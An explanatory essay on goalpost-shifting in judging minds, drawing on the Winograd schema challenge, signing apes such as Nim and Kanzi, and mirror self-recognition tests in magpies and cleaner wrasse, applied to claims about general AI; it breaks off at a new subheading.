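# Fixing Criteria for General Intelligence in Advance: Lessons from Animal Cognition for Claims about AI

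## What does it mean to move the goalposts?

To move the goalposts is to change the standard for a claim after someone has met it. People are often accused of this in two fields that study minds unlike those of adult humans. In comparative cognition, researchers set tasks for chimpanzees, crows, rats or fish and argue about which abilities the results show. In artificial intelligence (AI), the argument has lately turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level or better. People in both fields also make the opposite accusation, that someone has concluded far too much from a passed test.

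One test of language understanding shows how researchers can come to discount a result they once said would indicate thinking. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed giving machines sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asking what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that statistics about which words occur together would be little help in answering such questions, and that a program scoring close to 100% would very probably be doing something we would call thinking in a person. At a competition in 2016 no program did much better than guessing, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 questions. Davis and Morgenstern then reviewed the decade with Kocijan and other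 colleagues in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), and concluded that success on these questions does not establish common sense, let alone intelligence.

In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that a juvenile chimpanzee had beaten university students at a spatial working-memory task, which requires holding locations in mind for a short time. The result drew a lot of attention, but the chimpanzee had trained heavily and the students had not. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) recounts that students did substantially better than the chimpanzee when Cook and Wilson gave them equivalent training in 2010. Anyone who had concluded from the first score that young chimpanzees have better working memories than people had overread the pass, mistaking a difference in practice for a difference in ability.

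### What a criterion is

A criterion is a stated condition that a subject must meet before observers attribute an ability to it. One example is near-human accuracy on a hidden set of trophy-and-suitcase questions.

Many criteria rest on an operational definition, which defines an ability by what an observer can see and measure. For example, if "teaching" means behaviour that functions to improve another individual's learning, researchers can look for it in species that cannot explain their behaviour. Laland and Seed report that some ants, bees and meerkats teach in this sense. Such definitions still carry assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes scientists who credit a species with empathy once they find emotional contagion, the spread of a feeling from one animal to another. That inference assumes one philosophical account of empathy and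 would fail under rival accounts.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One large comparison of species used two tasks to measure inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back an automatic response, but scores on the two tasks did not correlate. If both measured the same ability well, subjects who scored high on one should tend to score high on the other, so either one of the tasks measures something else or the scores are too noisy to tell.

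It also matters whether a criterion is meant as a necessary or a sufficient condition. Every subject with an ability meets a necessary condition for it, so a failure counts against the subject. Only subjects with the ability meet a sufficient condition, so a pass shows that the subject has it. In Gallup's mirror test, an animal passes if it uses a mirror to investigate a mark on its own body. Passing is doubtful as a necessary condition for self-awareness. Gorillas may fail because they avoid eye contact, and dogs fail but pass a version based on the smell of urine.

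Passing the trap task is probably not enough to show that a subject understands causes. The subject has to push food out of a tube without dropping it into a hole. Children, capuchins, apes and corvids (the crow family) can all do this. But when experimenters change the apparatus so that the trap looks the same but works differently, most chimpanzees and corvids fail to adjust, while preschool children usually succeed.

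The Winograd dispute was about whether passing the test is sufficient evidence of understanding. Levesque and colleagues argued in 2012 that a pass would show a great deal, and that a program giving wrong answers plainly had serious gaps in its understanding. The 2022 retreat was only from the first claim.

### Two errors that trade against each other

Goalpost shifting means changing a criterion because a subject met it, without a reason that would have counted before the result. A later change that does have such a reason is not goalpost shifting. Goalpost shifting is a common cause of missed abilities, where an observer denies an ability that the subject has. It is a fault in procedure, so a person can commit it and still be right about the subject by luck. The opposite error is a false credit, which results from overattribution, or crediting a subject with an ability that the evidence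 does not show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* states the basic trade-off. For any given test, a high bar produces more missed abilities and a low bar produces more false credits. The Winograd questions illustrate how severe this can be. Levesque and colleagues had in mind a test of about 50 questions. In the trials that Kocijan and colleagues list, people mostly score between 90% and 96%. This example assumes 92% for a typical person and 90% for the program of late 2019, and treats each question as an independent draw. With a pass mark of 45 out of 50, the person passes about 79% of the time and the program about 62%. A pass mark of 48 lowers the program's chance to 11%, but it also lowers the person's to 23%. If the 2022 verdict is correct and the program had no common sense, the stricter mark prevents many false credits but also fails most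 people. No pass mark does well here because the two scores are too close together, so only a different test could tell the person from the program.

Animal researchers usually guard against crediting animals with abilities they lack by adopting a default explanation, which they accept unless the evidence rules it out. Most often this is associative learning, in which an animal links a stimulus or an action with what follows it, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food. Some such guard is reasonable because people can see intentions where there are none. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly everyone described the shapes as fighting or chasing one another.

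The guard can also create problems. Starzak and Gray, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observe that a critic can construct an associative account of any experimental outcome after the fact. A sceptic who insists on ruling out every such account has therefore set a criterion that no animal could meet. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich also worries about circularity. If researchers favour associative learning whenever associative and cognitive accounts both fit, it will look more common than it is, which will then seem to justify favouring it. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls the resulting error "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them.

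### Did anyone change their mind?

People who complain about moved goalposts usually say that "we" moved them. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025, is a typical example. It argues that we raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Chess mattered less as a proxy for thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 drew little attention in 2025 when it passed the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. A score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam didn't cause much alarm either.

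When people say that "we" have moved the goalposts, they may be comparing statements by different people. Suppose that in 1990 one researcher says that good chess requires intelligence and another says that it does not. After Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov in 1997, the first stops commenting and the second gives interviews. To a newspaper reader, the standard seems to have risen, though neither researcher has changed their criterion.

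Something like this happened with the Turing test. Levesque and colleagues objected in 2012 that it rewards deception and that its judges can disagree over the same transcript, and they cited several earlier critics who had refused to treat it as the ultimate test. None of these critics would be moving the goalposts if they were unimpressed by GPT-4.5's performance on the test.

The Winograd test had early dissenters too. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow problem without making progress on language understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the proposers whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Hofstadter could dismiss the 2019 scores without moving the goalposts, but Davis and Morgenstern could not. To their credit, they and their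 co-authors wrote that Hofstadter and the other doubters had been right.

To accuse someone of moving the goalposts, we therefore need to know what that particular person said before the result. In a large field, somebody will have objected in advance to almost any test. An early objection clears the person who made it, but not those who took it up only after a machine had passed.

### What exactly changed?

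People can change a criterion in several ways, most obviously by changing the test itself. After programs had done well on the original Winograd questions, Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems, and filtered out those that a simple classifier could solve from surface cues. Kocijan and colleagues note that a program soon scored 91.2% on WinoGrande too, but they judge that there had been little progress in common sense.

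A second possibility is to keep the test but change the pass mark. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed that welfare policy treat an order of animals as sentient once at least one of its species shows at least one credible indicator. Michael Woodruff wants many more indicators. Rachael Brown would sometimes accept weaker evidence, if several lines of it point the same way. They disagree partly over which error to fear more. Birch argues that when a policy depends on the answer, the standard of evidence should reflect how morally serious a mistake would be.

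The goalposts can also move when the test and the pass mark stay the same but people change what they take a pass to show. This happened to the Winograd questions in the 2022 review. The same change is in question for the mirror test, now that a fish has passed it. Such changes are easy to overlook because the score stays in the record and only the inference from it is dropped.

Finally, the word for an ability, or its definition, can change. When Clayton and Dickinson showed in 1998 that western scrub-jays remember what food they hid, where and when, they called the ability "episodic-like memory", which doesn't imply that the bird relives the event. The definition of "tool" also varies. Laland and Seed point out that under the common definitions, which require a tool to be detached from whatever it rests on, fewer than 1% of animal genera use tools. A broader definition that includes spiders'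 webs and birds' nests makes tool use common without any animal doing anything new.

The best-known remark on the subject concerns this last kind of change. In the autumn of 1960, Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania, strip leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish termites out of a nest. According to the Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever*, the prevailing belief was that man is the tool-using animal. Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps* quotes the reply of her mentor, the palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans."

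Leakey's options follow from three statements that cannot all be true: whatever makes tools is human, these chimpanzees make tools, and chimpanzees are not human. At least one must be rejected, but logic alone does not determine which. Rejecting the first was surely sensible, and it meant changing a criterion because a subject had met it. Whether such a change is legitimate depends on the reason for it.

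### Why look at animals?

Researchers in comparative cognition have long had this argument, mostly in print. Their record is useful partly because animals, unlike people, cannot describe what they remember or imagine, so the only evidence is behaviour. A scrub-jay, for instance, can store extra food in a room where there was no breakfast on past mornings. Laland and Seed see no way at present to know whether a bird that does this imagines itself in the next day. Researchers therefore have to say which behaviour they will accept as evidence, and their critics can attack the choice.

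Observers also start with strong views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's labels from 1983 are still used: "romantics" expect animals to share many human abilities, and "killjoys" expect the opposite. Such expectations can even affect how results are scored. Young children readily copy pointless steps in a demonstration, while great apes mostly leave them out. Researchers have described this as a failure by the apes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could equally say the apes chose the more efficient solution and the children missed it.

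Scientists once thought that only humans made tools, manipulated symbols, planned for the future and understood intentions, but they later found at least some form of each ability in other species. Laland and Seed write that, to their knowledge, later research has shown every scientific attempt to isolate what is unique about human cognition to be inflated. Some researchers openly changed their minds. Michael Corballis had long stressed human uniqueness in mental time travel, but in 2013 he accepted that it was continuous between humans and other animals, after recordings from rats' brains showed cells firing in sequences that matched maze routes the rats had not just taken.

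The sceptics do not always lose. The students did overtake the chimpanzee, and in 2021 Laland and Seed still found no unambiguous evidence that other primates can pass a test of understanding false beliefs. They conclude that people differ from other animals in how many abilities reinforce one another, rather than in any single trait. This conclusion can be tested, because it implies that no other species consistently outperforms humans across several cognitive domains, though an unfriendly reader could still call it another retreat.

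That conclusion is about breadth, and so is the word "general" in "general intelligence". A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at everything else. For this reason, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats level and generality as separate dimensions. Both bear on OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived with its model Astra. Breadth is harder to test than a single ability because any test samples only a few of the tasks that the claim covers. In people, scores on different cognitive tasks correlate, and a single statistical factor, *g*, accounts for more than 40% of the variation, so a good result on one task is some evidence about the others. Rats and mice show a similar pattern, but the primate data are less clear. Nobody can assume the correlation in advance for a new kind of subject. The Winograd test's designers did roughly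 that when they supposed that a system able to handle their questions would know much more. Kocijan and colleagues later conceded that a pass would show proficiency only in the domains that the questions covered, which left out many others, including needlework and farming. A criterion for general intelligence therefore has to specify which tasks count, how well the subject must do on each, and how many failures are allowed.

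## Why did signing apes not settle the question of ape language?

Language, like general intelligence, is made up of several abilities, so anyone who asks whether an ape has language must decide which of them count. The first experimenters hardly faced this problem, because their apes learned to say so little. They raised chimpanzees in human homes and tried to teach them to speak, and after six years a chimpanzee named Viki could say about four words. Apes cannot physically make most speech sounds, so her failure was little evidence about her mind. From the late 1960s, researchers taught apes hand signs or keyboard symbols instead. The apes learned dozens of these, and people then had to agree on whether that counted as language.

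### What would have counted?

In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett published the best-known list of criteria, thirteen "design features" of human language. Some concern voice and hearing and don't apply to signing, but others became central to the argument about apes. Words are mostly arbitrary, meaning they need not resemble what they stand for. Speakers can refer to absent things (displacement) and can produce and understand sentences that nobody has used before (productivity). They also build meaningful words out of meaningless sounds (duality of patterning).

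Hockett's list is useful for comparing species, but it does not specify how many features an animal needs to count as having language, or what behaviour would demonstrate each one. Washoe, the first chimpanzee to learn signs, once heard a dog bark and made her sign for "dog". She could hear the dog but not see it, so it is unclear whether this was displacement.

Washoe's teachers, the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner, began working with her in Nevada in 1966 and adopted a much more definite rule for counting a sign as part of her vocabulary. Three observers had to report the sign on separate occasions. Washoe then had to make it on fifteen consecutive days without having just seen a trainer make it. According to *Language Instruction in the Laboratory*, a book chapter on the ape projects, she had met this standard for 132 signs by the age of 51 months. As her vocabulary grew, Washoe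 had no occasion to use most of her signs on a given day, so her trainers began drilling her with "What's this?" to meet the daily requirement.

The Gardners also ran tests in which the person recording Washoe's answers could not see the object she was naming, and about 60% of her answers matched the object. They had no comparable safeguard for combinations of signs. With minor exceptions, they did not report the order of signs, so "more tickle" and "tickle more" were treated as the same combination. Yet they counted Washoe's use of order in early sentences among their most significant results. Her most famous combination was "water bird", which she signed on seeing a swan. She may have been coining a name, or she may have been answering "What's that?" twice, once for the water and once for the bird.

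### Nim passes

In 1973 Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to collect a proper record, hoping to find that a chimpanzee could learn grammar. His subject, Nim Chimpsky, was named after Noam Chomsky, the linguist who holds that only humans have grammar.

In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) credited Nim with a sign only after three independent observers had reported, on different occasions, that he used it spontaneously, and he had then used it spontaneously on each of five successive days. A use counted as spontaneous if it occurred in an appropriate context and no teacher had moulded his hands, prompted him or shown him the sign. By September 1977 Nim had 125 signs. Between his 18th and 35th months, his teachers also recorded 19,203 utterances of two or more signs, in 5,235 different sequences.

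The researchers thought regular sign order might be the simplest way to show that an ape's utterances are grammatical, and they found a good deal of it in Nim's two-sign utterances. He put "more" first 974 times and second 124 times. When he combined a transitive verb with "me" or "Nim", he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times.

The researchers had to rule out two mundane explanations for Nim's combinations of signs. He might have memorised them, but he had produced more than 2,700 different combinations of two or three signs, which the researchers judged too many for a chimpanzee to learn by rote. Or he might have had a habit of putting certain signs first and others last, whatever he combined them with. If so, multiplying the frequency of a pair's first member in first position by the frequency of its second member in second position would predict how often that type of pair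 occurred. Across 124 such predictions, the correlation with Nim's actual signing was 0.0036, or almost zero. By these tests, his pairs of signs seemed to follow rules.

Other results were less encouraging. Nim's vocabulary almost tripled in the last 19 months of the project, but his average utterance stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, whereas children's utterances grow steadily longer. His longer utterances mostly added repetition. His most common pair of signs was "play me" and his most common triple was "play me Nim". His longest utterance had sixteen signs and began "give orange me give eat orange".

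### What the teachers were doing

Rodriguez (2009), in *Hanging from the Language Tree*, recounts that Terrace had already ended the project and was reviewing videotapes for a book when he noticed the teachers' hands. In a 2011 letter to The New York Review of Books, Terrace wrote that he had watched the same tapes many times, focusing on Nim. Nim's teachers had been making the same or similar signs about a quarter of a second before he signed. Terrace called his earlier finding a "false positive".

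The team then analysed three and a half hours of tape from nine sessions and compared Nim with children at a similar stage, using other researchers' published figures for the children.

| | Nim | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances that follow an adult's without a clear pause | 87% | 69% |
| Utterances that repeat some or all of the adult's and add nothing | 39% of those in the row above | 18% of all utterances |
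| Utterances that repeat part of the adult's and add something new | 7% | 21% |
| Utterances that overlap with the adult's | 71% | very few, on limited data |

The figures in the second row are percentages of different totals. As a share of all his utterances, Nim's 39% comes to about 34%, still nearly double the children's rate. Most of the overlaps occurred because Nim began signing before his teacher had finished.

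Nim had met the stated criteria, but an analysis that nobody had planned overturned the conclusion. In practice, "spontaneous" meant that no observer had noticed a prompt. Neither Nim's teachers nor the many visiting experts who were fluent in sign language had realised how much he depended on the person in front of him, and using three independent observers doesn't help if all three miss the same thing. The new evidence was surely relevant, though, since anyone in 1973 would have agreed that a chimpanzee copying its teacher is not composing sentences.

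Terrace and colleagues wrote that the tapes invalidated the case for grammar. This is fair in the sense that grammar had not been proven, but the team did not show that copying had produced the regularities.

A few hours of tape cannot show what the teachers signed before each of Nim's 19,000 utterances. The researchers also conceded in a note that when Nim first combined "more" with a given sign, a teacher usually had not modelled the combination. Nobody has fully explained the order in his signing.

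### Was it Nim or his schooling?

The Gardners, their former student Roger Fouts and others replied that American Sign Language has freer word order than English, so the apes' loose order did not show that they lacked grammar. But fluent signers have other ways to show who does what to whom, such as moving a verb sign from one point in space to another, and there is no evidence that any of the apes did this. The apes' trainers, most of whom were not fluent, signed in English order.

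Other critics blamed Nim's upbringing. He had 60 temporary teachers in under four years, and Terrace and colleagues themselves advised that any future project use a small, stable group. Gaustad charged that Nim's sign lessons were separate from the rest of his life. Terrace replied that he knew of no basis for this, and his team had found no systematic difference between Nim's signing at home and in the classroom.

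The critics' best evidence came from Nim himself, whom Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager visited in Oklahoma some years later. When they drilled him on names, he behaved much as he had on the old tapes, but in relaxed conversation he signed more spontaneously and repeated less. An orangutan named Chantek, whose trainer avoided drills, reportedly imitated in only 3 to 4% of his utterances. So the teaching probably caused some of the copying. But neither case provided evidence of grammar, and Nim still signed almost entirely to get things.

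Terrace had weaker evidence for extending his finding to other apes. His team found that in one film of Washoe, all 35 of Washoe's multi-sign sequences followed a prompt or a similar utterance by the teacher. Francine Patterson, who taught the gorilla Koko, objected in *The New York Review of Books* in 1981 that film-makers cut such footage, which makes timing and sequence unreliable. She was right that this kind of analysis requires continuous videotape, but *Language Instruction in the Laboratory* notes that she had released little beyond summaries.

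### Kanzi and the demand for equal criteria

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh changed both the teaching and the test. Kanzi, a bonobo, picked up keyboard symbols as an infant while she was trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. In a study published in 1993, she tested how well he understood spoken English. According to Semioticon's *Kanzi vs Descartes*, a review of her later book, she sat behind a one-way mirror so that he couldn't read her face, and gave him 660 new requests, once each. Some were deliberately odd, such as putting water on the vacuum cleaner. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-and-a-half-year-old girl.

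This was much better evidence than "water bird", though it came from one bonobo and one child. It is less clear how much grammar Kanzi needed. The review points out that, when asked to throw the lettuce to the turtle, he did not throw the turtle to the lettuce. But someone who knew only the words "throw", "lettuce" and "turtle" would probably also throw the lettuce to the turtle. To isolate grammar, an experimenter needs pairs of requests that differ only in word order and are equally sensible.

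Savage-Rumbaugh, with the philosopher Stuart Shanker and the linguist Talbot Taylor, argued in 1998 that everyone who judges a claim about language should use the same method, with the same questions and pass marks for apes and children. If a child who fetches the right object has understood the request, then so has an ape who does the same.

Judging apes and children by the same standard is a good rule, but it does not favour apes as much as its proposers hoped. Terrace and colleagues had already accepted that a young child's first word combinations, taken alone, are little reason to credit the child with grammar. They credited children with grammar because of what comes later, when utterances become more complex and children make systematic errors that suggest they are trying out rules. Equal treatment therefore means withholding credit from both apes and children on the early evidence,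 and giving it to either if the later evidence appears. The same rule applies to arguments against apes. The psychologist Katherine Nelson objected that young children interrupt too, so interruption can count against Nim only to the extent that he did it more than they do.

### Did linguists move from words to syntax?

Shanker complained in the mid-1990s that linguists raised their demands each time Savage-Rumbaugh met them. Semioticon gives a similar history, in which the requirement changed from labelling objects, to showing Hockett's design features of language, to understanding new utterances.

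The record does not support the simplest version of this complaint. Productivity was on Hockett's list six years before Washoe arrived in Nevada, and the Gardners themselves claimed that she used order in sentences, so critics who then examined her sentences were testing the Gardners' own claim. The review also names no one who accepted labelling as sufficient and later rejected it.

*Seidenberg on Singer and Nim* (2011) argues that the apes may not have had words in the first place. An ape can sign "banana" because doing so gets it bananas, without understanding that the sign names a kind of thing. Seidenberg, who was a graduate student at Columbia during the project, agrees that the bar went up, but says this was because the data were poor. Asking for better evidence of the same ability is different from asking for a greater ability, and people who complain that the bar was raised tend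 to confuse the two.

The complaint is stronger in Kanzi's case. In 1979 Terrace and colleagues accepted that comprehension could test grammar if experimenters excluded cues from meaning and context. Savage-Rumbaugh's mirror removed some of those cues. A critic who had accepted that test in advance should have told her which cues remained, and could not simply insist that only producing sentences counts. When the philosopher Peter Singer raised Kanzi's case in 2011, Terrace did not mention it in his letter of reply.

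Some sceptics had set a standard that no ape could meet. Patterson pointed out that Thomas Bever, one of Terrace's co-authors, had earlier written with two colleagues that even fully successful chimpanzee studies would be irrelevant to whether language learning is special to humans. Holding that position does not require moving the goalposts, but only because no result could have changed it.

### Calls in the wild

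More recent researchers have avoided the teacher problem by studying the apes' own calls. In *Extensive Compositionality in the Bonobo Vocal System* (2025), Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend asked whether bonobos combine calls so that the meaning of the whole comes from the meanings of the parts. They took their criterion from linguistics, which distinguishes two kinds of combination. A "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, so the meanings add up. In "bad dancer", "bad" modifies "dancer", since a bad dancer may be a good person. Earlier work had suggested that animals manage only the first kind, so the harder standard had been published before the bonobo result.

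The researchers recorded 700 bonobo calls and combinations and noted about 300 features of the context of each. They then mapped the calls by context, adapting a method linguists use to estimate word meanings. Four combinations met the criterion for compositionality, three of them of the harder kind. No human had prompted the callers, but the meanings are still the researchers' inferences from context. To find out what the combinations mean to other bonobos, experimenters would have to play them back and watch how the listeners respond.

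## What happened to the mirror test when a fish passed it?

Researchers never settled on one test for language, but they have had one for self-recognition since 1970, when the psychologist Gordon Gallup tried the mirror test on chimpanzees. The list of species said to pass grew slowly over the next five decades, and nearly all were mammals with large brains. In 2019 a team based in Japan reported that a reef fish about six centimetres long had passed, but they declined to conclude that it was self-aware.

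### The test that Gallup designed

In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), Gallup describes giving wild-born young chimpanzees a full-length mirror for ten days, one animal at a time. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would to a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began picking food from between their teeth in front of the mirror, grooming places they could not otherwise see, and making faces.

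Later researchers describe three phases that an animal should go through before anyone marks it. It first treats the reflection as another animal. It then makes repetitive or unusual movements, as if to check whether the reflection moves too (contingency testing). Finally, it uses the mirror to examine its own body (self-directed behaviour).

Gallup was already convinced by what he had seen, but he doubted that others would be, so he added the mark. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. He had tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no feel or smell. After the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marked places before and after he returned the mirror. Touches rose more than 25-fold, a result that he recalls in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* "didn't require any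 statistics."

He also marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and reacted to the reflection as if it were a stranger, so Gallup inferred that the others had learned to recognise themselves during the ten days. Three species of monkey failed even after up to three weeks with a mirror. Gallup took a pass as evidence of a concept of self, because he thought an animal without one could not work out whom it was looking at.

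### Pigeons, tamarins and magpies

In 1981 Epstein, Lanza and Skinner trained pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies in front of a mirror. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, Anderson and Shillito compare this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They point out that the pigeons showed no other sign of recognising themselves, such as using the mirror to preen. Another team later failed to reproduce the result. The rule against training came after the pigeons passed, but it followed from the purpose of the mark, which was to confirm self-inspection that Gallup had already seen.

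In 1995 Hauser and colleagues dyed the hair tufts of cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, and counted looking longer at the mirror as a sign of self-recognition. Gallup and his co-authors objected that a tamarin would also stare at a stranger with bright purple tufts. They added that the animals never touched the dye and seemed to be scratching an itch. Hauser's team later conceded that it could not repeat its finding. Critics raised both objections again, in slightly different forms, when the fish passed.

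By 2008 de Waal, the critic of "anthropodenial", counted the four great apes, bottlenose dolphins and Asian elephants as species with strong evidence of self-recognition in a mirror. Nobody had fixed how many individuals must pass before the species gets credit. Only one of the three elephants tested had passed, and roughly 40% of chimpanzees pass.

Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, then reported the first bird to pass the test. They put stickers on the throats of five magpies, where the birds could not see them directly. Some stickers were brightly coloured. Others were black and barely visible against the black feathers. These served as sham marks, to control for the effects of being handled and having a sticker attached. The birds wore each kind of sticker both in front of a mirror and in front of a non-reflective plate. Two of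 the five scratched and pecked at the marked area significantly more when they had a coloured sticker and a mirror than in the other conditions, and they stopped once the sticker was off. De Waal (2008), in *The Thief in the Mirror*, judged the study better controlled than most work on apes and children, which generally lacked sham marks.

### Could the birds feel the stickers?

Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez repeated the magpie procedure with nine jackdaws, and none passed (*Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, 2014). The jackdaws removed their stickers about as often in front of cardboard as in front of a mirror, which suggests they could feel the stickers. These stickers were much heavier than the reported weight of the magpies' stickers, although the researchers found that reported weight surprisingly low.

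Later attempts to repeat the successes in birds failed. *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) lists the mark tests done on the crow family. Four of six Indian house crows passed in one study, but none of five passed in the next. In a second study of magpies, none of eight passed.

Their list also records how each team marked its birds. In studies that used stickers or stuck-on paper, 7 of 56 birds passed. In those that used food colouring, chalk or powder, which a bird is less likely to feel, none of 42 did. The two groups mostly contain different species, so this is only suggestive. Touch alone cannot explain the magpies' behaviour, since they largely ignored coloured stickers when they had no mirror. But a bird that faintly feels something on its throat and then sees a spot on the throat in the mirror may connect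 the two without having recognised itself from sight alone.

### The cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, so it has good reason to notice small spots on skin. It cannot touch its own throat, but like many fish it scrapes its body against rocks or sand to remove irritants. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, treated this scraping as the counterpart of a chimpanzee touching a mark with its finger.

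The researchers uncovered a mirror in the tanks of ten wild-caught fish. Seven attacked the reflection, most often on the first day, and the fighting had stopped by day seven. Around days three to five, the same seven made odd movements, such as dashing along the glass or approaching it upside down, and each fish favoured one or two of these. Other wrasse, which had never seen a mirror, made no such movements when shown a real fish behind glass. From day five, the fish with mirrors spent more time close to the reflection without fighting. The researchers presented these changes as the three expected phases, but reserved judgement on whether the odd movements were really contingency testing.

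They then marked eight of the fish at night, under anaesthetic, by injecting a spot of soft plastic, one millimetre by two, under the skin. Four fish had the mark on the throat and four on the side of the head. The team watched each fish with a mirror and no mark, with a mirror and a transparent sham mark, with a brown mark and the mirror covered, and finally with a brown mark and the mirror uncovered. In the last condition, three of the four throat-marked fish scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None of the four did so in any other condition. When the team put the same brown marks on the mirror, the fish neither scraped nor tried to remove them.

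The contrast is striking, but it comes from three fish, and the team settled on its measure after seeing the data. Fish with marks on the head also scraped more in the last condition. The researchers excluded these fish because three of the four had scraped their faces before getting the coloured mark, and kept throat-scraping as the measure because it had never occurred outside the last condition. This choice makes the result look cleaner than it might have been. It is also unclear why the fish that scraped most, 16 times, is missing from the table of the seven fish that made the odd movements, since Kohda and his co-authors wrote that all three scrapers had gone through the earlier phases.

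### Three readings of a surprising pass

Kohda's team set out three ways to interpret the result:

- The scraping is not self-directed, so the fish did not pass.
- The fish passed and is therefore self-aware, as Gallup's original interpretation implies.
- The fish passed, but passing does not show self-awareness.

They chose the last. They think that the fish perceives the reflection as part of its own body, and that this does not require self-awareness.

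They also argued that, because researchers had accepted scraping as self-directed in dolphins, anyone who rejects it in fish should explain the difference or risk "setting moving goal posts". They thought it untenable to treat a pass as evidence of self-awareness in one species but not in another.

The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but the other claim is too strong, because there is a lot of other evidence that chimpanzees recognize themselves. De Waal reports that chimpanzees use his sunglasses as mirrors to inspect their teeth, and says the mark is hardly needed with apes. Someone who has seen this can, without prejudice against fish, treat the same test result as stronger evidence in a chimpanzee than in a fish.

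*PLOS Biology* published the paper with a note that expert reviewers had been both positive and negative. It also ran an accompanying commentary by de Waal, the paper's academic editor.

### Which of de Waal's conditions were new?

De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, gave three conditions for a valid test: self-directed behaviour must have replaced social reactions before the animal is marked, the mark must be purely visual, and the animal must not have been trained. He thought the fish fell short, mainly because their mark was injected under the skin, which probably hurts or at least irritates.

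The sham mark did not satisfy de Waal, because it showed that feeling a mark does not by itself make a fish scrape but left open whether feeling and seeing it together do. He had evidence from rhesus monkeys, which fail the ordinary test. Some monkeys with surgical head implants used a mirror to groom around them. Others learned to touch visible marks after thousands of trials in which experimenters paired a spot of laser light on the face with an unpleasant sensation. De Waal called this kind of test a "felt mark test", a term from his 2016 book. He also objected that the fish had only one stereotyped response, which fish commonly make without mirrors.

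Some of these demands were decades old by 2019 and others were not.

| De Waal's demand in 2019 | Its history before the fish | The 2019 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed behaviour before the mark | Gallup worked in this order in 1970 | Doubtful, since the odd movements are hard to interpret |
| A purely visual mark | Gallup chose his dye for this reason | Not met |
| No training | Gallup and colleagues, and de Waal himself, had said this about the pigeons | Met |
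| A control for feeling and sight combined | De Waal accepted sham marks as sufficient in 2008; the monkey studies date from 2010 and 2015 | Not met |
| Ideally, a response never seen without a mirror | Absent from de Waal's 2008 account, which counted rubbing the spot | Not met |

So the objection about touch was fair to raise against the fish. Gallup had published the basic requirement long before, and work with monkeys had since given a specific reason to worry about sham marks. But de Waal applied the objection unevenly. In the same commentary, he listed magpies among the species that had succeeded, although magpies can presumably feel stickers too and Soler's team had raised the problem five years earlier.

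His complaint about scraping is harder to defend. Birds also scratch themselves every day, yet in 2008 he had accepted a magpie scratching its throat with its foot. He did concede that a fish would not be expected to scrape itself if it took its reflection for another fish.

De Waal's larger proposal was to treat self-awareness as a matter of degree rather than something a species either has or lacks. Animals such as the robin, which keeps attacking its reflection in a window, are at the bottom of his scale. Cats and dogs learn to ignore their reflections. Some monkeys and parrots can use a mirror to find hidden objects, and capuchin monkeys respond quite differently to their reflection than to a stranger. In one experiment, females made about 38 times as much eye contact with the reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey. Great apes are at the top. No animal is at zero, since even a monkey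 jumping onto a branch needs to know whether the branch will bear its weight. He tentatively placed the wrasse with the monkeys.

The idea predates the fish result. De Waal helped run the capuchin study in 2005, and in 2008 he mentioned critics who held that every animal must have some sense of self. But that year he still called the mark test the gold standard, and after the fish passed it he wanted researchers to stop using mirrors as the litmus test. His scale accounts well for animals that understand mirrors without passing the mark test. Each level would need its own tests, and he asked for a larger set of them, including some that do not depend on vision.

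### Brown marks, blue marks and marked neighbours

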